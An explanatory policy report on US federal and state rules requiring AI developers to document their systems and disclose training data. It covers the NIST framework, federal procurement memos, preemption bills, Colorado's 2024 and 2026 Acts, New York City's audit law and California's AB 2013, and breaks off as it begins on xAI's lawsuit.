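# US federal and state rules on AI documentation and training-data disclosure

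## What documentation duties are, and what the federal government asks for

A documentation duty is a legal requirement to write down specified facts about an AI system and keep the record, give it to someone or publish it. US federal agencies recommend record-keeping to anyone who builds or uses AI, and require documents from companies that want to sell to them. California and Colorado have put documentation duties into statute. Since 2025, Congress has argued over whether to write a national rule and whether to stop the states from writing their own.

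Researchers invented the documents before legislators took an interest in them. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, borrowing the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records a dataset's origin, contents and processing. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with the model card, a short document on a trained model's purpose, test results and limits. Developers often use the name "system card" for a document that describes a whole product, including its filters.

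These documents vary widely in how much they disclose. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls the cards a first line of transparency for a model's users, and then points to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the training data as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partners, and users and trainers. A reader learns almost nothing from that description about which data OpenAI used.

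Accountability, as the word is used here, means that someone outside the developer can learn what it did, check it and impose a consequence. So there are four questions to ask of any scheme:

1. What must the developer write down?
2. Who receives it?
3. Who can check it?
4. What follows if the document is missing or false?

### The NIST framework

The main federal guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department that has no power to regulate AI companies. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map covers what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. Measure covers testing, and Manage covers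 what the organisation does about the results.

Each function is divided into numbered outcomes, many of which call for documentation. Under Govern 4.2, teams "document the risks and potential impacts" of the technology they build or use. Map 2.2 calls for a record of a system's "knowledge limits" and of how people will oversee its output. Under Measure 2.11, organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. Measure 1.1 also calls for documentation of risks that the organisation "will not – or cannot –" measure.

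Suppose a company sells a tool that reads and ranks job applications for a retail chain's call centres. Under Map 1.1, its staff would write down the purpose of the ranking, the people it affects and the laws that apply, including employment discrimination law. Under Map 2.2, they would describe what the tool handles badly, such as applications in Spanish or careers with long gaps, and when a recruiter should overrule a low score. Map 2.3 covers the collection and selection of data, so if the tool learned from the chain's past hiring decisions, staff would record that there. For Measure 2.11, they would produce a table of selection rates by sex, race and age. Under Measure 1.1, they might note that the company cannot test the tool's effect on disabled applicants because few of them disclose a disability. Under Manage, they would record the risk that remains after all the fixes.

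That file could help a rejected applicant a great deal, but the framework does not give the applicant, the retail chain, or a regulator the right to see it. Companies have no office to file it with and face no penalty for not writing it. Measure 1.3 suggests regular assessment by independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who did not build the system, so a company can satisfy it with its own staff.

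NIST chose this design deliberately. It says that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and that organisations may pick some categories or apply all of them, depending on their resources and capabilities. The case for this flexibility is that risks depend heavily on context and one text has to serve organisations of every size and trade. A fixed list long enough for a bank would be too long for a small start-up. NIST also expects documentation to improve human review and bolster accountability "in AI system teams". That is plausible, but accountability within a team differs from accountability to outsiders. Nobody can show that a company fell short if it may choose its own outcomes and need not say which it chose.

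The framework has legal effect only when other rules use it. Colorado's 2024 Act, since repealed, offered a legal defence to firms that followed the framework, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they incorporate national standards.

NIST added a generative AI profile (a version of the framework fitted to one technology) on July 26, 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The profile is voluntary, like the framework, but goes further on training data. It suggests that organisations set policies for documenting the origin and history of training data, and check whether their use of proprietary or sensitive data is lawful. It also tells them to balance this transparency against the proprietary nature of their training methods, which leaves the developer to decide how much to reveal.

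NIST lists version 1.0 of the framework as "being revised" and gives no date for its successor. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, reported in March 2026 that the four functions and the bias outcome, Measure 2.11, were still in place. Outcomes such as Measure 2.12, which calls for a record of a model's environmental impact, are more likely to be removed.

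### A draft standard for model and dataset documents

NIST's other project deals with documentation directly. In July 2026, NIST published the first public draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), with one template for datasets and another for models. The model template has eight fields: identifying details, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identifying details are required. Governance is recommended, and the rest, including training, are optional. The dataset template is slightly firmer because it recommends a field on what the data contains and where it came from. A document could still name a model, give its version, leave out its training data and conform to the basic template.

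Beyond that minimum, the draft includes a default "profile" that adds detailed subfields and more requirements, although an organisation can use another profile if the default fits badly. Anyone may write a profile, and a profile may make an optional field required. The draft gives the example of a geographic area with its own policy requirements. A state could therefore take the federal template and make the training field compulsory.

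Amironesei and Dunietz write that accountability depends largely on the scope, detail and accuracy of what an organisation publishes. They add that staff often behave differently when they expect documentation to make their decisions visible, which is probably the best argument for documents that few people will read. But they also advise organisations to leave proprietary information out of public documents, and developers tend to treat the details of their training data as proprietary.

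Commenters wanted different things. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Richards, commenting on the same early outline for the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted a standard grounded in "operational realities". The July draft leaves systems out, on the grounds that documentation practice at that level is less mature. This is a real gap for the hiring tool, because the model may be one component among several, and the applicant's outcome also depends on the cut-off score and on what the recruiter sees.

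NIST took comments until September 16, 2026, and says the next revision may be the final one. The text then goes to INCITS/AI, a private-sector committee that can propose it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Any resulting standard will also be voluntary.

### Where federal expectations bind

Federal documentation requirements are enforceable mainly where the government is the customer. On December 11, 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on buying large language models. It directs agencies to obtain enough information to judge whether a model meets two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Both come from a July 2025 executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI".

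In every solicitation for such a model, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- resources that help users work with the product properly
- a channel for users to report outputs that breach the principles

An agency that needs more can ask for it. The memorandum's examples include the results of bias tests and how the vendor ran them, the system-level instructions that shape a model's answers, and any training done outside the United States. They also include changes a vendor made to comply with rules from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which is broad enough to cover California and Colorado. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

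Unlike NIST's framework, this scheme specifies who receives the documentation and attaches consequences to non-compliance. Vought tells agencies to mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a breach. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly lie to get paid, so a false card could in principle cost a vendor far more than the contract.

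The memorandum's weak point is how the cards are checked. Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that it sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, does not require vendors to disclose where training data came from, and lets vendors evaluate themselves. An earlier purchasing memorandum, M-25-22 of April 2025, does require independent evaluation, according to Hickok, but M-26-04 never mentions it. The case of xAI's Grok gives the complaint some support. By Hickok's account, xAI released Grok 4 with no system card, later published one that acknowledged political bias but included little on remedies, and then issued a card for Grok 4.1 that does not contain the word "bias". Agencies kept using Grok throughout.

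The requirements also have gaps. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the large developers already had contracts. The requirements do not cover models that agencies acquire under a free open-source licence. The documents go to the agency, and no one has to publish them. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget office renews it.

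Companies that sell nothing to the government are still subject to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. A model card that reports tests the developer never ran could qualify. The FTC has much less power over a developer that publishes no card, because that developer has usually made no claim to disprove. A first offence tends to end in an order about future conduct, and the company can be fined if it breaks the order. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

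### Bills on training data

These federal measures don't let a novelist or photographer find out whether a developer trained on their work. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, coded forty laws, rulings and policy documents, mostly from the United States and the European Union. None creates a general duty, owed to authors, to acknowledge the use of their works in training. Developers and data suppliers hold the evidence of that use.

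Members of Congress have proposed several ways to require disclosure of training data. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Representative Adam Schiff introduced in 2024, would have required developers to send the Register of Copyrights a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in their training data at least 30 days before release. Developers who failed to do so would have faced a fine of at least $5,000. In February 2026, Schiff, by then a senator, and Senator John Curtis proposed a similar requirement in the CLEAR Act.

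Under Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work could obtain a subpoena for the training records. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work. This is the strongest answer to the fourth question in any of these bills, because withholding the records would hurt the developer in a lawsuit. But the burden would fall on owners, who would have to suspect that their work had been used before they could request the records.

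Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would put training-data disclosures in a dedicated document called the Training Data Use Record. It would also create a national framework that displaces state AI laws.

### The fight over state laws

Congress has tried more than once to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. Republicans were circulating similar language again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

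President Trump then bypassed Congress with an executive order, dated December 11, 2025, that plainly targets documentation laws among other state AI laws. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so this one directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

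In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative proposal. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it called for preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and setting a "minimally burdensome" national standard, while leaving the states some authority. The aim was to avoid "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations". Supporters of a single rule also argue that a model is the same product in every state, that small companies are least able to afford legal advice on fifty sets of rules, and that without a federal rule the largest state in effect sets the rules for the others.

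The states answer that Congress keeps proposing to remove their rules without putting anything comparable in place. Forty attorneys general from both parties argued that the 2025 moratorium would wipe out reasonable state efforts against known harms while Congress had no scheme of its own. The states seem to have the better argument on documentation, because a developer can usually write one document that satisfies two disclosure laws, whereas two states' rules about how a model must behave can contradict each other. The patchwork argument is stronger where states define terms differently or set different deadlines, and it would grow stronger if dozens of states passed disclosure laws.

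Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would impose new federal duties on developers of the most advanced models and preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported, citing Trahan's office, that California's training-data law would be among those preempted. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

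The sponsors returned in July with the FRONTIER Act, which is aimed at the largest developers. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Outside audits would provide the independent check that NIST's framework and the purchasing rules both lack.

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026. In September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were before the two chambers, and McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick path to a law. State documentation laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or the state itself repeals or amends them, as Colorado did.

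## Colorado: documents that developers must give to business customers

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but its legislature replaced that law in 2026, before any company had to comply with it. Both laws require the company that builds a decision tool to give documents to the company that uses it, on the premise that the builder knows things the user needs to know. The documents in the 2024 Act supported a duty to prevent discrimination. The 2026 Act drops that duty and requires a shorter set of documents.

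### What the 2024 Act would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a person's access to education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or what the person paid for them.

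A developer of such a system had to give each deployer a high-level summary of the training data, a description of how it had tested the system for performance and discrimination, the system's known or reasonably foreseeable limits, and instructions for using and monitoring it. The Act gave model cards and dataset cards as example formats. The developer also had to state on its website which types of high-risk system it sold and how it managed the risk of discrimination.

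Deployers had to write more than developers did. Each needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, and had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the system. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its input and output data, the risk of discrimination, the steps taken against that risk and the plan for monitoring. Companies with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from both requirements if they did not train the system on their own data.

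Developers and deployers had a duty to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or foreseeable discrimination. A company that had produced its documents was presumed to have done so, but the state could rebut that presumption by showing, for instance, that an impact assessment ignored an obvious problem.

Companies did not have to file the documents anywhere, but the attorney general could demand them even without suspecting wrongdoing, and the company then had 90 days to produce them. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection law.

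The Act also encouraged firms to follow NIST's framework. A company that found and fixed its own violation through testing, internal review or user feedback had a defence if it otherwise complied with the framework or a comparable one. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes this as a defence for organisations that can "demonstrate alignment" with such frameworks. The company had to prove the defence, so it would have needed the records that NIST only recommends. Courts will no longer have to decide what it means to comply with such flexible guidance.

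### How the 2024 Act ended

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it. In 2025 they failed to agree on amendments and moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. They left the drafting of a replacement to a working group that Polis convened.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, partly on free-speech grounds. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side on April 24, four months after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, and argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The argument concerned the definition of discrimination. Companies had to guard against unlawful differences in outcome between groups, including unintended ones, but the Act exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants for the sake of diversity or to redress past discrimination. In the department's view, Colorado was pushing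 companies to take race and sex into account and excusing them when they did so in one direction. The state had a reasonable reply, which is that the Act reached only differences that other laws already prohibited.

A federal court halted enforcement on April 27 with what Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) calls a temporary restraining order. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that the state would not enforce the Act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Polis signed the replacement on May 14, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that it had broad support from both parties. The lawsuit probably sped up the state's existing effort to scale back the law.

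### What the 2026 Act keeps and drops

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
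| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Training data | High-level summary, plus how the developer checked the data for bias | Categories of data, "to the extent known" |
| Testing | Account of tests for performance and discrimination | Nothing required |
| Limits | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Instructions | Use and monitoring | Use, monitoring and human review |
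| Developer's public statement | On its website | None |
| Deployer's own analysis | Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | None; compliance records for three years |
| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of data, human review where technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Attorney general's access | Could demand the documents at any time | General investigative powers |
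| Leniency | Defence tied to the NIST framework | 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |

The grace period does not protect a company that violates the 2026 Act knowingly or repeatedly. The new law is wider than the old one in that it has no exemption for small organisations and covers nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. However, it no longer covers decisions about legal services, and it gives hospitals, doctors and insurers broad exemptions, except in their own hiring.

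The most important change to the developer's documents may be the removal of the words "reasonably foreseeable". A developer must now disclose the limits it knows about, but the Act does not require it to look for any. For example, a vendor that tests its hiring tool on disabled applicants and finds a problem must tell its customers, but it does not have to run the test.

Documentation of training data has a similar gap. Many decision tools run on a general-purpose language model that another company built. The 2026 Act excludes a chatbot that nobody markets or configures for consequential decisions, provided that its usage policy forbids them. It also does not count a company as a developer if its component ends up in a decision tool without its knowledge. The attorney general's August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational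 Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a vendor in the middle of the supply chain to obtain the documents that companies earlier in the chain created under the Act and pass them on. If the company that trained the language model owed no documents, the vendor has none to pass on and can truthfully write that it does not know what data the model was trained on.

The same draft sets stricter requirements for information the developer knows. The developer's description of the training data must give deployers "a meaningful understanding", including whether the data was sensitive or biometric. The developer may withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information, and must cite its legal authority for doing so. It must also find another way to supply the required information without revealing the secret.

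The documents also affect who pays when a tool discriminates. In a lawsuit under existing discrimination law, the court divides fault between developer and deployer, and the developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The Act voids contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other. Developers therefore have an incentive to state clearly what their products are for, but also to define that purpose narrowly so that customers are responsible for all other uses.

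### One refused loan under both Acts

Suppose a woman in Pueblo applies to an online lender for a $9,000 personal loan. The lender licenses a scoring model from a software company, the model gives her a low score, and the lender turns her down.

Under the 2024 Act, the software company would have kept its test results, described them to the lender, and given the lender a summary of the training data. The lender would have kept an impact assessment analysing whether the model disadvantaged, for example, older or Hispanic applicants. The applicant would have learned why she was refused, what kinds of data contributed to the decision and where the data came from, and she would have had a chance to correct errors and appeal. She would have had no right to see the impact assessment, but the attorney general could have requested it.

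Under the 2026 Act, the software company gives the lender the known categories of training data, the known limits, and instructions. The lender keeps its records for three years. Federal credit law already requires the lender to tell the applicant the main reasons for the refusal, and the Act lets the lender add to that notice instead of sending a second one. The Colorado Department of Law uses this case as an example in its August draft. In that example, the federal notice is enough if it also explains the applicant's rights and how to find out the model's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

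She can then have a wrong income figure corrected, but not the score itself. She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer has training and the authority to overturn the decision, and looks at the primary evidence without simply defaulting to the score. The lender can refuse if a review would not be commercially reasonable.

So she learns roughly as much about her own case as before, but the law no longer requires a record of how the model treats people like her. She can't see a pattern from one refusal, and if she sued for discrimination, her lawyer might ask for the lender's analysis and find that none exists.

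### The rules and the lawsuit in December 2026

The 2026 Act leaves much of the detail to the attorney general, who must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's office said on its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page that it would release a revised draft by September 23. It issued the draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, but had published no final rules by early December.

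The text of the Act does not make the January 1 effective date conditional on completed rulemaking, although the law firm Davis Polk describes it that way. If the rules are late, companies will probably still have to provide the documents, with less guidance on what to put in them.

It is less clear whether the lawsuit will affect the new law. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's challenge could still delay it, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described the litigation as continuing. But the suit and the April order concerned the 2024 Act, and on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the date for its replacement. A new challenge would rest mainly on the free-speech objection to compelled disclosure, because the Justice Department's equal-protection argument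 depended on a duty that no longer exists.

### What businesses and consumer groups want

Businesses complained that the 2024 Act was complex, expensive and vague. It required "reasonable care", a standard with a long history in injury law, but no court had applied that standard to a statistical model, and a company could not know in advance how much testing would be enough. The 2026 Act largely addresses this problem by replacing the open-ended standard with a list of documents.

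The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argues that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules appear, and that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs. Weiser's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this statement does not bind the office later. Technology and banking groups also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The case for more time is fair, since a small nonprofit may have only days between the final rules and the first decision they govern.

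Crenshaw is less convincing on the sources of personal data. The October draft requires deployers to name each source, including data brokers, and the Chamber wants them to name only categories, such as "public records". It argues that the Act's phrase "types, categories, and sources" would make no sense if companies had to name every source. One could as easily conclude that "sources" must mean something more than categories. Names are also useful in practice, because an applicant whose file contains someone else's bankruptcy has to know which broker to write to. The Chamber's objection to tracing data back through several brokers is stronger, because a lender may be unable to find out where its supplier's supplier got a record.

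Consumer groups think the draft rules are too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The Act itself caused a greater loss by dropping impact assessments, which would have made each employer or lender compare its results across groups, something no job applicant or borrower can do alone. Workers have the most to lose, because rejected borrowers get reasons under federal law, while rejected job applicants often get none. The 2026 Act requires only a description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The requirement to give the principal reasons comes from the draft rules, so the attorney general could still weaken it.

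### Evidence from New York City

Neither Colorado law has yet applied to anyone. The closest US evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results and notify candidates about the tool.

Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that has no tool from one that has decided its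 tool isn't covered or one that ignores the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the agency.

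Colorado has almost the same problem of scope, since a deployer there must first decide whether its tool "materially influences" a decision. Under the October draft, a tool is presumed to influence a decision if the person deciding saw its output and the decision matched it, unless the deployer can show otherwise. Crenshaw objects that this penalises a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool. That will sometimes happen, but the deployer has the evidence of how its reviewer worked. Without the presumption, Colorado would rely on the kind of self-assessment under which New York got only 18 audit reports.

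The comparison with New York is weaker in other respects. The New York studies looked at what employers published, whereas Colorado's documents pass privately from vendor to customer. A lender that may share the blame for a discriminatory model has reason to insist on getting them. Colorado's maximum penalty is also far above New York's $1,500, and its notices go to people who have just been refused something and are more likely to complain. But no outsider can repeat the students' search in Colorado, because the developer's documents never become public.

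Enforcement will depend heavily on the attorney general's staff. For the first year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 extra employees. From January 2028, the attorney general's office must report each year how many cases it has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation.

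## California's AB 2013: public summaries of training data

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data on their own websites. These summaries are public, unlike Colorado's documents, but the early ones contain little that artists, competitors or journalists could use. xAI is nevertheless asking a federal appeals court to block the law, at least against xAI and while its lawsuit continues.

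### Who must publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), signed by the governor on September 28, 2024, applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for Californians to use, whether free or paid. The newsletter Popular AI notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that the Act has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Act covers systems released since January 1, 2022, including the original ChatGPT. A developer must also publish a summary for any update that materially changes what a system does or how well it does it.

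The Act exempts systems that serve only security and integrity purposes, systems that operate aircraft in the national airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to federal bodies. Everyone else must cover twelve topics:

| Kind of information | What the summary must cover |
|---|---|
| Origin and rights | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them; whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent |
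| Contents | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers; types of data points |
| People | Whether the data includes personal information; whether it includes aggregate consumer information |
| Purpose and processing | How the datasets serve the system's purpose; whether and why the developer cleaned or altered them; whether it used synthetic (machine-generated) data |
| Dates | When the developer collected the data and whether collection continues; when it first used the data |

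Six of the twelve topics begin with "whether", so a developer can answer them with yes or no. For the others, the Act requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define the phrase.

### How "a description" became "a high-level summary"

The bill introduced in January 2024 required "a description" of the training data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), early amendments widened the bill to cover personal information and changes to datasets. The Assembly's privacy committee argued that Californians could not choose AI products sensibly without knowing what went into them. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because it wanted disclosure to expose biased data in AI that employers might use to hire and assess workers.

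Opponents objected that the bill was technically impractical, used loose definitions and did too little to protect trade secrets. Committee amendments then narrowed the definition of AI and replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary". The Senate version let developers give dataset sizes as ranges and added exemptions, including the one for aircraft. Opponents also wanted to limit the bill to high-risk systems, but the Senate limited it to generative AI.

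Lobbyists criticized the phrase "but not limited to" before the list of topics as too vague, but it stayed in the law. That phrase and "high-level summary" are both now at issue in xAI's lawsuit. The company complains that nobody can tell what a "high-level summary" is, while the state uses the same phrase to argue that the law requires little.

### A duty with no penalty of its own

AB 2013 does not name an enforcement agency, set a fine or provide for audits. Enforcement would probably come through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can sue a business for unlawful conduct and seek up to $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. A court could count a missing web page as a single violation, and a penalty of $2,500 would be negligible for a large developer. The EU, by contrast, can fine developers up to 3% of their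 worldwide turnover.

In January, Sokhansanj (2026) reported in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcement. The state's Justice Department has, however, asked for money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI.

Private parties can sue under the same law, but only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they can win only an injunction or restitution. A copyright owner would have to show harm from the missing disclosure, which is much harder than showing harm from the copying. Shen and colleagues also point out that an honest summary can help a copyright owner sue. A developer may therefore reasonably choose to disclose too little, because the risk of a penalty is smaller than the risk of a copyright suit.

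### What four companies posted

OpenAI's summary is a short page that covers its systems together. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says that it began collecting data around 2018, that it takes steps to reduce personal information, and that users can opt out of training. Apart from the date and the synthetic data, the summary is close to the one-line description in the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published before the law took effect.

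Google posted one brief statement covering all its generative AI, from Search and YouTube to Gemini. Google is somewhat more open than OpenAI about rights in the data. It writes that its datasets "may include or reference" material under copyright, trademark or patent, and that some contain personal or aggregate consumer information. But the Act requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include protected material, and Google does not say whether its datasets do.

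Shen and colleagues describe Anthropic's document as the most detailed of these three. In it, Anthropic tries to address every topic on the list and gives some information about how it acquired and processed its data. xAI put its summary on two pages of the safety framework it published at the end of December 2025. The summary names broad groups of data, such as public internet data and third-party material.

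Shen and colleagues judge even Anthropic's summary too general to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. The attorney general could still demand more, but if the state accepts OpenAI's page as sufficient, other developers will have little reason to write a longer one.

### An illustrator looks for her drawing

Suppose an illustrator in Oakland put a drawing of a heron on her public portfolio site in 2021, and Grok now produces herons that look a lot like hers. She reads in xAI's summary that the company trained on public internet data, so it may have used her drawing.

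Collection dates help an artist only if they rule out the use of her drawing. If a developer stopped collecting images in 2020, its model cannot have been trained on a drawing she made in 2021. A developer that began in 2018 and is still doing so could have obtained the drawing at any time since she made it. If a company named a public image collection as a source, she could search it herself, which is probably the most useful lead a summary could offer. But the Act does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

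Her remaining option is to sue for copyright infringement and ask the court for access to the data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by book authors, the court let the plaintiffs inspect OpenAI's training data. But a lawsuit is an expensive way to find out whether one work was used. The TRAIN Act, a bill in Congress, would let her subpoena the records if passed.

### Three gaps between disclosure and accountability

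The illustrator's problem is an instance of what Shen and colleagues call the specification gap, a mismatch between the purpose of a disclosure law and the information it makes companies disclose. They divide transparency into two levels. At level 1, a developer describes its data and where the data came from. At level 2, it gives access, in one of three forms:

- membership access, where someone submits a work and learns whether it is in the data
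- access to a sample or part of the data
- access to all of it

AB 2013 requires only level 1 disclosure, which is enough to tell whether a developer used any personal information or drew on varied sources. But the illustrator needs membership access, and an auditor checking whether a dataset represents Californians fairly needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even then, the auditor would not know whether the model is biased, because a developer can give more weight to under-represented examples during training, and no transparency law requires it to disclose that.

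An enforcement gap exists when the law requires disclosure but no one checks it. Advocates of AI documentation often compare it to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues reply that those labels have a poor record. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped using random sampling to verify labels. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained two court injunctions over misleading labels.

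Training-data summaries are harder to check than food labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but nobody can determine a training set's contents from the finished model. A model may have learned from a text that it never reproduces. It can also complete, word for word, a passage it never trained on by piecing together fragments of other texts. Shen and colleagues recommend research on better checks, such as hidden markers that owners could plant in their work and later detect in a model, and cryptographic proof that a developer trained on the data it declared.

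The impact gap would remain even if every summary were detailed and true. Few people would read the summaries, and those who did might find no alternative, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because over-reporting was less risky for manufacturers than leaving it out. Google's "may include" similarly protects the company but is too broad to be useful to readers.

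Supporters of the law reply that disclosure is a first step. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a court brief defending AB 2013, calls transparency about training data "the floor, not the ceiling". Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute describes transparency as "a prerequisite for accountability". They are partly right. If a published statement turns out to be false, the attorney general or a competitor can sue over it, and legislators can cite a thin summary when they argue for a stricter rule. But a developer that writes only "publicly available data" has said almost nothing that anyone could disprove, so the supporters' argument holds only if the state insists on specifics.

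Shen and colleagues also want to keep disclosure. They recommend a common format, a single website for all the summaries, an agency with the money to enforce the law, and disclosures that journalists, academics and nonprofits can interpret for everyone else.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before the duty began. It makes three constitutional claims.

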